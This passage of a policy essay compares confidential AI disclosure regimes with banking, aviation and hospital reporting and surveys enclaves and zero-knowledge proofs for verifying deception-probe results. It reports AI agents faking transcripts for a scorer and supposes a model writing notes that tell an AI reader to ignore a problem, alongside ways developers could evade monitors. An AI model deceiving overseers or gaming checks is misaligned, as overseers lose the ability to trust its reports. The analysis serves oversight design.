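| Tool | The probe, and the means to run it on the model with new inputs | A few approved evaluators, working on the developer's servers | Whether the model tells kinds of lie that nobody thought to test |
| Raw data | All 10,000 replies with their scores, and an account of the training | The regulator's technical staff, reading on the developer's premises | Also, whether the scores are genuine and how the probe handles other inputs |
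| Numbers | 200 flags, the threshold, the error rates and the sample sizes | The regulator, for its files | Also, whether the flagged replies are lies and the error rates are right |
| Conclusion | "We tested for deception and judged the risk acceptable" | The public | Also, how many replies the probe flagged and whether the number is rising |

Suppose the developer says its probe wrongly flags 2% of honest replies. If so, all 200 flags are probably false alarms. Evaluators with the tool could test the claim on honest replies of their own. The regulator's staff couldn't do that with only the raw data, but they could read the 200 flagged replies. If they found 100 lies among them, they would know the false-alarm rate was closer to 1% and the model had a real problem.

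An official who had only the numbers could not discover this and might close the file. But if the next report gave 600 flags at the same threshold and error rates, the official would at least know that something had changed, while members of the public might read the same conclusion both times.

Under this arrangement, a hacker who broke into the regulator's files would find the numbers, which could embarrass the developer but would be little help in copying or attacking the model. The replies and the probe would stay on the developer's premises. Because the developer could alter or delete them, the law would have to require it to preserve them and allow the regulator to inspect them at short notice.

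The regulator shouldn't have to use every tier every time. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access and minimal information may be enough for a minor update, while the deepest access suits a model with a large jump in capabilities or a release decision that depends on the test results. A rise from 200 flags to 600 should also prompt the regulator to send someone to read the replies that week.

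## Confidential reporting in banking, aviation and hospitals

Bank examiners already work much as an AI regulator would if disclosure were mandatory but confidential. They read sensitive records at the bank, keep their conclusions secret and can order the bank to fix the problems they find. Pilots, airlines and hospitals also report problems in confidence, but mostly by choice, and the law encourages them to do so by limiting penalties or lawsuits.

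| System | What the recipient gets | Who sees it | Permitted uses | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examinations | Almost any record the bank holds, whether it agrees or not | Federal and state examiners | Ratings, orders to fix problems, penalties | Formal enforcement actions, but no ratings and few findings |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Voluntary accounts of mistakes and hazards | Staff at NASA, who remove the names | Warnings and research, but rarely penalties | A searchable database of anonymised reports |
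| Airline flight-data programmes | Recordings from routine flights | The airline, with combined data going to the regulator | Finding hazards, and penalties only for crimes and deliberate acts | Little beyond general trends |
| Patient safety organisations | Voluntary reports and analyses of medical errors | The hospital and the organisation it chooses | Improving care, but rarely lawsuits | Anonymised national statistics |

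### Bank examinations

The examiners come from state agencies and three federal ones: the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. At a large bank, a permanent team of examiners meets managers and reads internal risk reports throughout the year.

Examiners summarise a bank's condition in a set of ratings called CAMELS. The letters stand for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can find cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk. They score each one, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5. Examiners also send the bank written findings and mark the urgent ones as requiring "immediate attention".

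In a May 2026 Federal Register notice, the regulators cite academic research showing that CAMELS ratings contain information about a bank that isn't readily available from public material. Supporters of a disclosure duty make the same claim about AI developers' internal diagnostics, but so far they have much less evidence.

The ratings are secret, as are examination reports, non-public enforcement actions and internal bank documents that discuss them. Mondaq's *FDIC Moves To Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules* (2026) explains that all of these count as "confidential supervisory information". A bank generally needs its regulator's permission to show any of it to an outsider. Even a bank with the best rating, a 1, can't advertise it, so customers have no reason to treat a bank's silence as a bad sign.

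The OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026) argues that banks and examiners need secrecy to speak candidly. Another argument is that publishing a poor rating could cause a run, in which depositors all withdraw their money at once and a bank that might have recovered fails.

In the summer of 2026, the FDIC and the OCC proposed relaxing these rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026), banks could share confidential findings with some service providers and possible merger partners without asking the regulator first. The recipients would have to sign a confidentiality agreement that the regulator could enforce in court. The proposals would also open up most information more than 25 years old. The comment period closed on 5 October.

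Under the OCC's proposal, information that a bank creates for its own business would not become confidential supervisory information just because the bank shared it with the OCC. An AI law could usefully include a similar rule. Without one, the developer in the opening example could give its 200 flags to a regulator and then claim that secrecy law prevented it from discussing them with anyone else.

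The regulators have also changed how they handle banks' most sensitive records. In a joint statement in July 2026, they promised to tell a bank within 72 hours if they discovered a material breach of its information (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). CISA had been far slower to warn the chemical plants. Examiners may also read documents at the bank, or on its own computer systems, instead of taking copies (Mondaq, *Federal Banking Agencies Adopt Coordinated Approach To Protect Highly Sensitive Information*).

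### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, over 94% of its deposits were uninsured, according to the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's inspector general. On 8 March 2023 SVB's parent company announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers tried to withdraw about $42 billion on 9 March, and California's bank regulator closed SVB on 10 March.

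The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review says Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. According to dates listed in the review, the oldest had been open since June 2019, and 15 had been open for more than a year, including 5 of the 12 that examiners had marked for immediate attention.

The Federal Reserve's *SVBFG and SVB Governance and Risk Management Target Supervisory Letter* (2022), sent that May, contained three of the urgent findings, which concerned the board, the risk-management programme and internal audit. The bank had until 31 August to deal with them, but all three were still open the following March.

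The ratings were even slower to change. Examiners gave SVB's liquidity a 1 in May 2021. That November they found basic weaknesses in how the bank managed liquidity, but did not lower the rating until August 2022, and then only to a 2, which still counts as satisfactory. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its main problems, and SVB failed before they delivered it.

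In April 2022, SVB also changed its model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their money in the bank, because it was breaching its internal limit on interest-rate risk. The change lowered the measured risk without reducing the actual risk. An AI developer could similarly raise its probe's threshold until the number of flags looked acceptable.

Access did not guarantee that examiners looked in the right place, either. Of the 31 findings, 20 were about governance and controls, many of them involving computer systems, and only one was about interest-rate risk. This gives some support to the regulators' May 2026 proposal to base CAMELS ratings more on material financial risks and less on policies and paperwork. But the proposal would also stop examiners from considering managers' responses to supervisors' recommendations when rating a bank's management, and a poor response was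 one of the clearest warnings at SVB.

Two Federal Reserve reviews give different reasons why supervisors were slow to act before SVB collapsed. The 2023 review partly blamed a policy shift that pressured staff to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting. A later review by Starling, an advisory firm, instead blames a longstanding "culture of risk aversion" and confusion over who could make decisions. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022. The Federal Reserve announced these findings in September without releasing the full report. Regulators, like AI developers, invite suspicion when they choose their own investigators. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the review appeared to "rewrite history",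 and had earlier objected to Starling's links to the official who led supervision until 2021.

The Federal Reserve's review of SVB also cites a 2011 study of 35 failed banks, which concluded that many examiners had identified the key risks but acted too late. Studies of failed banks leave out the banks that recovered because examiners quietly made them fix their problems, so secret supervision has probably worked better than these cases suggest.

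The published accounts of SVB's parent showed the bank's losses on bonds, but depositors couldn't have learned that examiners considered its risk management ineffective, or that in November 2022 they had told the bank its interest-rate simulations were "not reliable". After the bank failed, the Federal Reserve released more than two dozen confidential documents with its review, according to RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

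Publishing the supervisors' findings in 2022 might have forced Silicon Valley Bank to act while it still had time, or only caused the run earlier. Either way, secrecy removed the public pressure that might have made up for the supervisors' hesitation.

### Pilots' reports and flight data

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings.

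Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send safety reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares a report. The FAA can't use a report to penalise anyone unless it concerns an accident or a crime.

A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of it some other way, though the FAA can still record the violation. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violation on record in the previous five years.

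Flight-data programmes are closer to AI diagnostics because they use measurements from machines. An airline downloads recordings from routine flights and looks for problems, such as planes that approach the runway too fast. Under regulation 14 CFR 13.401, an airline with an approved programme gives the FAA combined data from many flights and must have procedures for correcting the hazards it finds. In return, the FAA promises not to use the data to penalise the airline or its staff, except for crimes and deliberate acts.

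Another set of rules, Part 193, lets the FAA withhold voluntarily submitted safety information from the public. The FAA can still disclose it to support a criminal investigation or correct a danger that nobody has fixed.

Reporting to NASA is voluntary, so the number of reports can't be used to measure how often something happens. In the early 2000s NASA surveyed more than 20,000 pilots to get a better estimate. The Associated Press reported in 2007 that the survey had found at least twice as many near collisions and runway incidents as other government systems showed. NASA had refused to release the results, partly because they might damage public confidence in airlines and hurt their business. Protecting airlines' business was a poor reason for a safety agency to withhold safety data. NASA later published some of the results, but its administrator questioned their reliability, so the extent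 of under-reporting is uncertain.

Regulators can also fail to use the data they have. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, then found 15,214 occasions in records from October 2021 to December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these they were much closer. The board's chair criticised the FAA for failing to notice the pattern in its own data.

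Leniency can also go too far. The FAA has a separate programme that spares airlines a fine if they promptly disclose a violation and stop it. Southwest Airlines used this programme in March 2007 to disclose that it had missed required inspections for cracks in the bodies of 46 aircraft. Those aircraft had made almost 60,000 flights since the inspections were due. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure but let Southwest keep flying aircraft it had not yet inspected. The case became public after other FAA inspectors complained to Congress, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

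Flying became much safer while these programmes grew. Between February 2009 and the collision in Washington, no crash of a US airliner killed more than one person. Airlines also got better cockpit warning systems, engines and training over the past few decades, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from confidential reports. The reports at least alerted airlines and regulators to hazards that no accident had yet revealed.

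### Error reports in hospitals

Doctors and nurses may hesitate to write down a mistake if a patient's lawyer can later read what they wrote. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 tries to solve this by protecting the error reports and analysis that a hospital sends to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that studies errors from many hospitals. Courts generally can't order anyone to hand over this material, and lawyers generally can't use it as evidence. There is a narrow exception for evidence of a crime, and the patient's own medical record isn't protected.

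By 2019, 59% of general hospitals in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, worked with one of these organisations, according to the health department's inspector general. Nearly all of those hospitals found the work valuable. But the government did not release any national data from the reporting scheme until that year, 14 years after the Act.

Hospitals have often fought in court over what the privilege covers. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court let the pharmacy chain Walgreens withhold error reports from a state regulator. Kentucky's Supreme Court read the privilege more narrowly in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), ruling that a hospital could not use the Act to withhold an incident report that state law required. The federal health department then issued guidance that the Act does not protect records a hospital must keep to meet other legal duties. In 2017 Florida's Supreme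 Court reached a conclusion similar to Kentucky's.

The narrower view seems correct, because otherwise a hospital could hide a compulsory record by sending a copy to the right organisation. But years of uncertainty may have made staff less willing to report, the problem the Act was meant to solve. An AI law could avoid that uncertainty by listing the logs and incident reports that developers must always be able to produce, and protecting only the extra analysis they do voluntarily.

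Privilege has not solved under-reporting. The inspector general reviewed the records of Medicare patients who were in hospital in October 2008, just before the Act's protections took full effect, and found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured 14% of the events that harmed these patients. A similar review for October 2018 found that hospitals had captured about half. The increase looks like good progress, though the later review may have counted more ways of capturing an event. Privilege can't help when staff don't report harm because they don't recognise it as a mistake, which is often the case.

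The evidence on safety is mixed. The inspector general found that 27% of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered some harm during their stay in October 2008, and 25% did in October 2018. A large 2022 study in the medical journal JAMA found that harmful events became much less common between 2010 and 2019 among patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia and those having major surgery. Neither study isolates the effect of the Act.

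### What an AI law could copy

Requiring AI developers to give supervisors confidential access is practical because so few companies train the largest models. Silicon Valley Bank had about 20 supervisors after it passed the threshold for closer supervision. Teams of that size for six AI developers would total about 120 people. That would be a small agency, though it would struggle to hire that many people who could tell whether a probe worked.

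The case for secrecy is weaker for AI than for banking, because AI has no real equivalent of a bank run. Depositors who leave a bank take away the money it needs to survive, whereas losing customers reduces an AI developer's income without making its model any more likely to deceive people. An AI overseer could therefore publish more than bank examiners do, such as the number of overdue findings at each developer, while withholding details that would help attackers or rivals.

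SVB's history also suggests that each serious finding should have a deadline and a consequence. The Federal Reserve review suggests restricting what a bank may do while it has serious weaknesses in its risk management. Suppose an examiner discovers that the developer in the opening example has never measured its probe's false-alarm rate. The developer might get 30 days to measure it, and would have to stop using the model to write code if it missed the deadline. A senior official could extend the deadline, but only by giving reasons in writing.

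Ratings should also expire. The satisfactory ratings that SVB earned as a smaller bank made its new supervisors reluctant to downgrade it. Brundage and colleagues propose that an AI audit's findings should lapse when their key assumptions no longer hold, so a good result for one version of a model wouldn't automatically carry over to the next.

They also want a body to audit the auditors. Banking shows that this isn't enough by itself, since the Federal Reserve's board rated the San Francisco branch's supervision of large banks "Strong" in 2022, the year before SVB failed.

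An AI law could adopt aviation's rule of protecting mistakes but not deliberate acts, though lawmakers would have to specify whose acts count. OpenAI's agents faked transcripts, but nobody has shown that any employee intended the deception. A developer that promptly reports such behaviour should keep its protection from penalties. It should lose that protection if a manager deletes the 200 flags from a summary, or if the company reports a danger and then carries on as before, as Southwest did.

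Engineers could report that kind of concealment to a body that, like NASA, cannot fine anyone. They would then not have to choose between the company and a prosecutor. However, the body could not promise them the anonymity that NASA can offer a pilot.

### Anonymity with only a few developers

A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, so removing the name can conceal who wrote the report. If only six people at a company work on deception probes, a manager could work out who wrote a report about one of those probes even if it had no name on it. Protection from dismissal would therefore be more useful to an AI engineer than a promise of anonymity.

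Companies' figures are just as hard to hide. Suppose five developers report a total of 100 incidents in a year, and the regulator publishes only that total. If four of them have published their own figures, which add up to 70, anyone can work out that the fifth reported 30. With only two developers, each could learn the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total.

Descriptions reveal even more. Readers would obviously recognise OpenAI and Hugging Face in an anonymised account of agents breaking into a company that hosts AI models. As with California's annual report under SB 53, removing enough detail to hide the two companies would leave other developers with almost nothing they could use to prevent a similar attack.

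A rule against publishing figures that cover fewer than ten companies would block every table about an industry with only five. Waiting a year before publishing would protect some commercial secrets, but it wouldn't make the companies any harder to recognise.

It would be more honest to name the developers and publish a few comparable figures for all of them on the same day, such as the number of serious incidents and how many remain unresolved. Developers would then know in advance what the public would see, and wouldn't rely on anonymity that a competitor could undo by subtraction.

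## Technical ways to check a measurement without handing over the model

Secrecy rules protect a measurement once an overseer has it. Developers can also limit what the overseer receives, so that there is less to leak. The options range from letting the overseer's staff read records at the developer's office to giving them only a mathematical proof that the developer did a calculation correctly. The methods that reveal least are the hardest to run on a large model, and an overseer that sees less is less likely to notice a problem it wasn't looking for.

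### Reading on the developer's premises

In supervised reading, the developer puts the agreed records on its own computers, and the overseer's staff read and search them there. They can leave with notes unless the developer forbids note-taking, which the FRONTIER Act would allow. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, including personnel screening, escorts, temporary accounts that expire automatically and a record of every file a visitor opens. Organising all this takes the developer's staff away from other safety work.

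Supervised reading needs no new technology and suits open-ended questions. METR could hardly have found the gap in OpenAI's transcripts without reading the agents' messages. But reading is slow. At one reply a minute, one person would need about four weeks of full-time work to read the 10,000 replies in the opening example.

The overseer also has to trust that the records are genuine. It can detect later changes by keeping a cryptographic hash of the records, which is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. On the next visit, the overseer recomputes the hash and compares it with the one it kept. This doesn't reveal changes the developer made before the first visit.

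### Running approved analyses through an interface

An evaluator can study a model's internals by sending the developer a program to run on the model. The developer's server checks that the program is of an approved type, runs it and returns the result. For example, an evaluator might send a new probe with 500 prompts and get back 500 scores, without seeing the weights or activations. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements like this as structured access.

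The developer has to restrict the results as well as the programs. A probe's score is a weighted sum of activations, so an evaluator could read a single activation by submitting a probe that gives it a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0. If a layer has 5,000 activations, 5,000 such probes reveal them all. An evaluator who did this at every position of a customer's conversation could use the method of Nikolaou and colleagues to recover the text. The developer can prevent this by returning only totals over many replies, but then the evaluator can't investigate a single suspicious reply.

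The evaluator also has to trust the server, because the developer could run a different model or substitute answers, and this is hard to detect from the answers alone. The developer also sees the evaluator's prompts and could train the next model on them. There appears to be no published trial of such an interface on a leading company's closed model, so it is unclear how well it would work in practice.

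### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave can stop the developer from secretly changing the program or reading the evaluator's prompts. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash, producing a signed statement called an attestation. Anyone can check that the attestation came from a genuine chip and that the hash matches the program they expected. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's owner can't read the data, using a temporary key that it destroys at the end.

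To use an enclave, the developer and the overseer first agree on a program. Both check the attestation. The developer then sends in its model and the overseer sends in its test prompts, both encrypted. The program runs, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot, which ran on an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI. It tested GPT-2, a small public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the program and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time.

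OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot missed its main goal, because neither side supplied anything confidential. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a company would not accept for its best model.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that also leaves a public record. Its attestation contains hashes of the model, the audit program and the test data, along with the result. A customer can later check that the model answering their questions has the same hash as the one that passed the audit.

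They tested it on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, using enclaves on Amazon's ordinary processors. This setup processed 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The uncompressed model on a graphics chip (GPU), with no enclave, processed 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000. The enclave caused only a little of this cost difference of about 48 times, because the same number of ordinary processor cores without an enclave reached only 2.04 tokens a second.

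The most important trial so far took place in 2026. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report that they ran Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an H100 enclave. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested it on unpublished prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts about harmful content. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) claim in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts.

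That second claim depends heavily on trusting Google. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer collude. In this trial the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. The researchers had planned to let hidden code use only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out of the enclave. But converting all of Gemini's code was too much work, so some of it went in without inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. The trial therefore protected the prompts well against accidental leaks into training data, but much less well against deliberate cheating by Google.

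An independent cloud company could reduce this problem. Auditors could also repeat the audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that users could choose which attestation to trust. However, Schnabl and colleagues point out that a single broken enclave could then leak the model, so each extra manufacturer makes the secrets less safe. Researchers have broken enclaves, for example by measuring side effects of a computation or interfering with the chip.

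Model size is another obstacle. The H100 in the trial had 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model with a trillion weights needs at least 13 such chips if each weight takes one byte. Trask and colleagues plan to extend their method to clusters of chips, but the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about the model. The slowdown they quote, less than 5%, is NVIDIA's figure, and they did not measure it themselves. They think the harder problem is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. A regulator could reduce that time by approving a standard program for every developer. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on such evaluations, which it hopes will inform voluntary standards.

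### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the overseer has to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, not a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and sends the overseer the result, with a proof that the result came from those weights. The overseer checks the proof on its own computer and learns nothing else about the model.

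Much of the proof uses a method called sumcheck, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. A neural network mostly multiplies tables of numbers, and each entry in the resulting table is a sum. Suppose the developer claims that a sum of about a million (2^20) terms equals *v*. Each term has a 20-digit binary label. The developer replaces the first digit with a variable, *t*, adds up the terms over the other 19 digits and sends the overseer the polynomial this gives, *g*(*t*). The overseer checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = *v*. It then picks a random number, *r*, and the developer must show that the sum at *t* = *r*, which has half as many terms, equals *g*(*r*). After 20 rounds only one term remains, and the overseer checks it against the commitment.

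A developer with a false *v* has to send a false polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at at most two points, so a random *r* almost always exposes the difference. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws these random numbers from about 2^124 possibilities, so the developer's chance of getting a false sum through all 20 rounds is at most 40 in 2^124, or less than 1 in 10^35. For steps that aren't sums, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

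Proofs are slow because the developer must account for every intermediate number in a kind of arithmetic that AI chips handle badly. In June 2026, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* still described proof systems for language models as early-stage infrastructure. But costs are falling quickly. Solberg's system proves a run of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds. This costs 6.4 cents on one GPU and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

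Each of Solberg's proofs reveals a little about the weights, so they aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model completely. He describes a system from Anthropic, FlashProve, that does hide the weights and works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion of them. Maverick uses only about 16 billion weights for any one token, so the proof takes much less computation. By default, FlashProve proves only the next token after a passage of text, so checking a whole reply takes more work or a looser test.

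Other researchers save time by checking only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to every intermediate number, then reveals a few that the checker picks at random. If one check had a 10% chance of catching a fake, 44 independent checks would catch it 99% of the time. But every check reveals some of the model's weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports proofs of the computation in sampled layers of models with up to 70 billion weights, but only one run at that size.

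| System | Model size (weights) | What it does, and how long it takes | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, as Xia and colleagues report | 13 billion | Proves 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable, by Solberg | 32 billion | Proves 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve, as Solberg reports | 400.7 billion | Proves a run on 1,024 tokens in about 9 seconds, averaged over a batch of 24 | Yes |
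| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 7 billion | Commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals samples | No |

The times come from different chips and cover different tasks, so they are only a rough guide to which system is fastest.

Sable and FlashProve both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary AI calculations give slightly different results depending on details such as how many requests the chip handles at once. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. Unless the developer gives customers the whole-number version, the proof covers a slightly different model from the one they use.

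Claims about training are much harder to prove. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of fine-tuning takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself, so a developer couldn't realistically prove that it had never trained a large model to avoid its own probe. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers a faster alternative, which proves that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor has chosen, however long the training took. For a model with 13 billion weights, the parts of the calculation it covers take about 131 seconds per 512 tokens. This could confirm a test result, but not how the developer achieved it.

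### Checking a claimed flag rate of 0.3%

Suppose a developer has logged one million replies and says its deception probe flags 0.3% of them, or 3,000. An overseer could check this with an enclave, without reading a single reply:

1. The developer commits to the model, the probe (with its threshold) and the log by giving the overseer a hash of each. For the log, it hashes every reply together with its conversation and a random number, which stops anyone from identifying a short reply by guessing it. It then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash is left, after 20 rounds.
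2. The overseer draws a random sample of replies. It must do this after the developer has committed, or the developer could tidy up the chosen replies first. Both sides should contribute to the random numbers, so that the overseer can't pick out a particular politician's conversations.
3. The developer sends the model, the probe and the sampled conversations to the enclave. The enclave checks them against the three hashes, runs the model on each conversation to get its activations, and applies the probe.
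4. Only the flag rate leaves the enclave, with an attestation that includes the three hashes.

To estimate a rate *p* to within *e* at 95% confidence, the overseer needs about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*² replies. For a rate of 0.3% and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.003 × 0.997/0.001², or about 11,500 replies. If the true rate is 0.3%, as the developer claims, the overseer should expect about 34 or 35 flagged replies, and a count between 23 and 46 would be unsurprising. If the true rate is 0.6%, the overseer should expect about 69, and would get 46 or fewer less than 1% of the time.

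The overseer could use a smaller sample if the developer also revealed which of the million replies it had flagged, as a list of ones and zeros with no text. The overseer could then count the 3,000 flags itself and use the enclave only to check a random sample of the list. If 3,000 randomly chosen entries all matched the enclave's results, the overseer could be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the list was wrong. In practice, a few scores very close to the threshold might differ by accident, so the rules would have to allow for a few mismatches.

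The enclave's speed matters even for a sample. If each of the 11,500 conversations had 4,096 tokens, the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues would need almost ten months on one machine, while the GPU they used for comparison would need less than three days. If someone extended Solberg's prover to cover the probe, it would take about 12 days on one GPU and cost about $740. But 11,500 proofs are more than half the number that would reveal a closed model's weights, so the overseer couldn't safely repeat the check.

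### Missing replies, other models and bad probes

The procedure shows that a particular probe, run on a particular model, gives roughly the claimed rate on a particular log, but not that the log is complete. If the probe flagged 10,000 replies and the developer deleted 7,000 of them before computing the hash, every later check would confirm a rate of 0.3%, when the true rate was about 1%.

The developer could make it harder to hide replies by committing to its log every hour, before it knew which ones would look bad. The overseer could also compare the number of replies with a separate record, such as customers' bills. Internal use may leave no such record, and a developer could still hide a conversation by never logging it.

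A developer could also commit to last month's better-behaved version of a model while customers or its own engineers use another. The enclave can partly check for this, because running the committed model on a logged conversation also gives the probability of each token in the reply. If many of those probabilities are very low, a different model probably produced the reply.

Another option is to check activation fingerprints, which are compressed summaries of a model's activations. Research listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a method that detects a heavily compressed substitute model with an AUROC above 0.999 from two output tokens. A slightly retrained model may be harder to detect than a compressed one. The system by Schnabl and colleagues gives the strongest assurance because it also runs customers' conversations in an enclave, but that would be very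 expensive for a popular service.

Finally, the probe might not measure deception. An enclave will reproduce a probe's score even if the probe does no better than guessing on unfamiliar lies. The overseer could use the same enclave to test the probe on labelled replies kept secret from the developer, much as AVERI tested Gemini on secret prompts. The developer then couldn't adjust the probe to pass. The test set would need to be large, because a false-alarm rate of just 0.3% could account for every flag. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the overseer would need about 3,000 honest replies with no false alarms.

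### Letting an AI system read the records

An overseer might have questions that a number can't answer, such as whether engineers ever used the probe's score as a reward in training. The evidence might be in notes that describe the company's most valuable methods. If an AI system read the notes, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, the overseer could learn the answer without learning the methods.

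An enclave could certify which AI system read which documents and what instructions it was given, but not that the AI's summary was correct. The overseer couldn't check the summary against the original documents, as METR could at OpenAI.

The choice of system also matters, because the developer's own model might share the faults of the model under investigation, and the developer would understandably refuse to show its methods to a rival's model. A model with public weights, chosen by the overseer and run in an enclave, is a reasonable compromise.

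The records themselves may mislead the reader. OpenAI's agents faked transcripts for a scorer, and a model that expected an AI to read its records might similarly write notes aimed at that reader, or even instructions to ignore a problem.

A summary can also leak the secret it is supposed to protect. A page of text is long enough to describe a training method, so the developer would want to approve the summary first, and could then tone down the criticism. Fixed questions are safer because twenty yes-or-no answers can convey at most 20 bits, far too little to describe a training method.

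The overseer can test an AI reader by hiding documents with known problems among the real ones. If the reader finds 45 out of 50, its true success rate on such documents is probably between 78% and 97%. Real problems may be harder to spot than planted ones, especially if someone has tried to hide them.

AI readers are therefore most useful for deciding which documents people should read on the developer's premises. If the material is too sensitive for people to read even there, an AI reader's report of "no problem found" is weak evidence that no problem exists. A report that the engineers trained on the probe's score is more useful, because the overseer can then insist on seeing the page that shows it.

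## Where the comparison with human medical disclosure fails

Enclaves and proofs mostly protect the developer's secrets. Comparing a model's internal diagnostics to medical records fails mainly because medical secrecy protects the patient, while secrecy about a model protects the company that examined it. A developer could easily use the comparison to defend confidentiality, since doctors usually keep medical records private even from the state, and some researchers already describe AI faults in psychiatric terms. The rules for pilots' medical examinations and for faulty products fit AI better.

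### Psychiatric language for AI faults

Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018), in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, proposed treating harmful AI behaviour as a psychological disorder. They expected advanced systems to become too complex for formal analysis, so they wanted engineers to borrow psychiatry's methods. Their plan included a catalogue of AI disorders modelled on the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. They also wanted readings of a system's internal states, which they compared to brain scans. The deception probe in the opening example is roughly the kind of reading they had in mind.

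*Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025) catalogues 32 AI dysfunctions under names such as "Obsessive-Computational Disorder". Watson and Hessami stress that the psychiatric terms are only an analogy, but the terms can still obscure an ordinary fault. One of their test cases is a caching bug that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. An overseer would learn more from "caching bug" than from "Cross-Session Context Shunting", which is one of the possible diagnoses they list.

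*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) sets out criteria for when a state in a machine corresponds to a human psychiatric process. Researchers must show that an experience caused the change in the machine by comparing it with an identical copy that did not have the experience. They must rule out other explanations, especially that the model is only continuing the kind of text it was trained on. The results must also match one theory of the human psychiatric process where rival theories predict something different.

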